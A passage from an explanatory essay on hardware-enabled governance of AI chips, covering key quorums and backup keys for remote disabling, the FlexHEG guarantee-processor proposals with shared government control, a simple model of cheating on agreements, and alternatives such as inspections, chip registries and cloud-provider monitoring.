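|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

If chips stop on an off command, owners are safest when the command needs all three keys, because a thief would have to steal every key to stop the chips. A deadman's switch stops chips when nobody can sign a license, so letting any one key sign is safest for owners. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a similar rule for governments, in which a license from any one of several major states is valid and a chip stops only if all of them refuse. But any one of those states could then license a smuggler or exempt its own companies from the rules.

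#### Ten batches, ten keys

To see what separate keys would change, take the earlier example of a million chips worth $30,000 each and divide them into ten batches. If each batch's key has an independent 1 percent yearly chance of a compromise that ruins the batch, the expected loss is

10 × 1% × $3 billion = $300 million a year,

exactly as with one key for all the chips. The chance of losing at least one batch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, instead of 1 percent. But the chance of losing two or more is only about 0.4 percent, and the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. That tiny figure is meaningless if one vault holds all ten keys.

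Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could deliberately buy up a compromised batch. If a compromised batch were disabled, a cloud company would lose about a tenth of its chips at every site instead of all the chips in one building. It could then move a hospital's programs to the chips that still worked.

#### A backup key that stays offline

The key used to sign everyday licenses has to be available all day. A designer could add another public key to the chip and keep the matching private key in a vault. That private key would be used only to sign orders telling the chip to accept a new everyday key. If a thief copied the everyday key, the authorizer could replace it without replacing any chips. The chip would need permanent memory to record the change, because otherwise the thief could switch it back by resending an old order.

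The vault key most needs a quorum, because anyone who stole it could lock out the authorizer. Its custodians would use it perhaps once a year, so they could meet in person and read what they were signing. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, already uses its most important key this way, in filmed ceremonies that require at least three of seven appointed volunteers.

### Independent and published designs

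Petrie's mix of security blocks limits what an attacker gains from a flaw in one type. But the chip works properly only if every type accepts its license, so each type adds another way for the chip to fail. If each of three types had a 1 percent chance of a flaw that rejected valid licenses, the chance that at least one would wrongly stop chips would be about 3 percent.

Aarne and Petrie apply the same idea to countries that distrust one another. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to let forbidden work through. They hope the extra hardware would raise the cost of security only from something like 5 percent to 10 percent, which they think buyers could accept. However, the design would protect the owner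 less well than it protected the rules, because either bloc could still stop the chips by hiding a trigger that made its own processor give a wrong answer.

Publishing the design would let buyers search for such triggers. Attackers could study it too, but a state's laboratory might be able to reconstruct a secret design anyway, while most buyers could not. Open-source security processors, such as OpenTitan, already exist. Publication doesn't guarantee that a design is safe, since Dual EC, the random number generator in Juniper's firewalls, was a published standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together from scratch and justify every choice to one another, which would take much longer than approving an existing product.

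### Vetoes and exemptions

Letting owners veto stop orders would protect smugglers as well as honest owners, because a chip cannot distinguish between them. A better compromise would be to let an owner postpone each order once, by 48 hours. A hospital would then have time to challenge a forged order, while a smuggler would gain only two days. The delay would be unacceptable for an emergency stop.

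Owners could instead have a veto over new rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to create one is to let owners decide whether to install updates, because they will choose those that give them more freedom. But they could also refuse a fix for a flaw that lets them cheat.

Hospitals are hard to exempt because a chip cannot detect how people use its results, and exempting particular chips would create a black market in them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes fallback rules that would leave a basic set of permissions in place after a license expired. Chips in a small cluster with slow outside connections could run anything, and larger clusters could run specific programs that authorities had permanently approved. A hospital's diagnostic model could be one of those programs, even in a large cloud data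 center. But the authorities could not withdraw their approval if the model later proved dangerous. *Technical Options* adds that nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback rules without the cooperation of the chips' owners.

### Shared control in the FlexHEG proposals

The most ambitious attempt to combine these safeguards is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues described in three April 2025 reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a separate guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could produce signed records of how much computation went into a model without revealing the model. It could also block work that broke a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could control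 the rules.

If governments shared control, the factory would store each government's public key in the guarantee processor. The processor would install a rule change only after verifying signatures from enough of those governments. Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires every government to sign, so that a majority cannot impose rules on a rival. Each set of rules would expire after about three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules.

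The expiry date would give each government a dangerous veto, because every chip would lock if one government refused to sign the next set of rules. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer governments, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. With only three governments, two could still withhold an extension until the third met their demands. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. A signing device that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones might prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

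#### Reports or enforced rules?

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on reports would probably be more stable than one that chips enforced. If chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could advance quickly while its rivals' chips stayed limited. With reports alone, the rivals could drop the limits as soon as they detected the cheating.

In their simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat would win if there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth *W*(1 − *c*)*q*. They suggest that an agreement could hold if *W* is 1.5, *c* is 10 percent and *q* is 75 percent. But cheating would then be worth 1.01, slightly more than keeping the agreement. If faster detection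 reduced *q* to 60 percent, the value of cheating would fall to 0.81.

#### What exists so far

In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described FlexHEGs as "conceptual hardware modules". *Technical Options* aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027 and outlined a development project costing $10 million to $100 million. It estimated that deployment could begin within two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing systems. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as a plausible idea without a working prototype, and gave a lower rating, "speculative", to a system in which several parties must approve a training run. Such a system would need a rule for what happens when one party doesn't answer.

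Engineers have tested some related parts. Before the FlexHEG reports appeared, a prototype used existing security features to test an AI model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. El-Hadedy's 2026 gate performs some of a guarantee processor's functions but lacks a tamper-resistant enclosure and shared control.

### More parts and wider powers

Critics reply that safeguards make a system more complicated, and therefore more prone to flaws. FlexHEG would need an enclosure, a guarantee processor, an update system and software that could recognize forbidden work spread across thousands of chips. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through the guarantee processor would slow the chip.

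Proponents answer that experts can inspect a published design and that firmware updates can fix mistakes. This is convincing for a small circuit that checks signatures, but much less so for software that detects dangerous training runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that nobody could justifiably trust the whole system until it had been widely used, and predicts that early versions will also need physical inspections.

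Critics also worry that governments will expand a limited feature once it is in every chip. Petrie suggests that future licenses could permit only particular models or approved programs, and that the security blocks could record what a chip has done. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers within a year of announcing it as optional. With FlexHEG, an update could change who has to approve later updates.

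David Dalrymple, who conceived FlexHEG, originally wanted permanent limits on future rules, such as a ban on making chips report to the authorities. He and his co-authors later concluded that this was probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" so precisely that a chip could detect either one in a proposed update. The firmware that enforced the definition could never change, so it would have to be correct from the start. They also doubted that governments would choose to limit their own powers.

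The proponents also argue that new rules would need the consent of several rival governments. They add that governments that considered AI as dangerous as nuclear technology would impose some oversight anyway, perhaps with less privacy. Requiring consent is a good defense against one government's ambitions, but it would not prevent an expansion that all the governments wanted.

Proponents also point out that a FlexHEG limited to reporting would give governments no new power to stop chips, but an update could make the same guarantee processor start blocking work. A physical limit would be more durable, because no update can turn a monitor into an off-switch if it can measure a chip's activity but has no circuit for interrupting it.

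### The same ends without a built-in control

Governments can pursue many of the same goals without adding anything to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, only one of which depends on security features inside the AI chips. That layer would reveal the most about how the chips are used, but it would require unusually secure chips from suppliers that the parties might not trust.

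Inspectors can visit data centers now, and counting chips takes little effort. If 10 percent of a company's declared chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 29 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But inspections take a lot of work, and Ansari notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors would learn little about what the chips did between visits.

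Inspectors could use sales records to decide where to look. A registry would track each chip from manufacture to disposal. Ansari thinks such a registry is achievable soon, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities could make advanced chips in 2023. Customs data can also reveal suspicious routes through other countries. But a registry shows only the last reported owner, so a shell company that resells its chips and disappears leaves a false record.

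Cloud companies can already stop a customer's work by suspending the account. For billing, they record which chips each customer rents and for how long. Software that examines signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of 10,000 harmless jobs, the company would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

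Customers can also divide their work among several cloud companies. Ansari cites an analysis in which a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 separate runs. The companies would have to share customer information to detect this, which would create its own privacy risk.

Control through cloud companies has some of the same dangers as a remote-disable feature. An intruder with an administrator's account could cut off many customers, and the US government could order American companies to stop serving a foreign hospital. But the hospital could move to another provider or buy its own chips, and a cloud company could reverse a mistaken suspension without replacing any hardware.

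*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that simpler methods might make its own proposal unnecessary if rival states trusted one another enough. Those methods work least well against a secret data center that runs its own smuggled chips, because inspectors cannot visit a building they have not found and no cloud company can cut off the owner's access to the chips. A deadman's switch could stop the chips without anyone knowing where they were, unless the smugglers had found a way around it.
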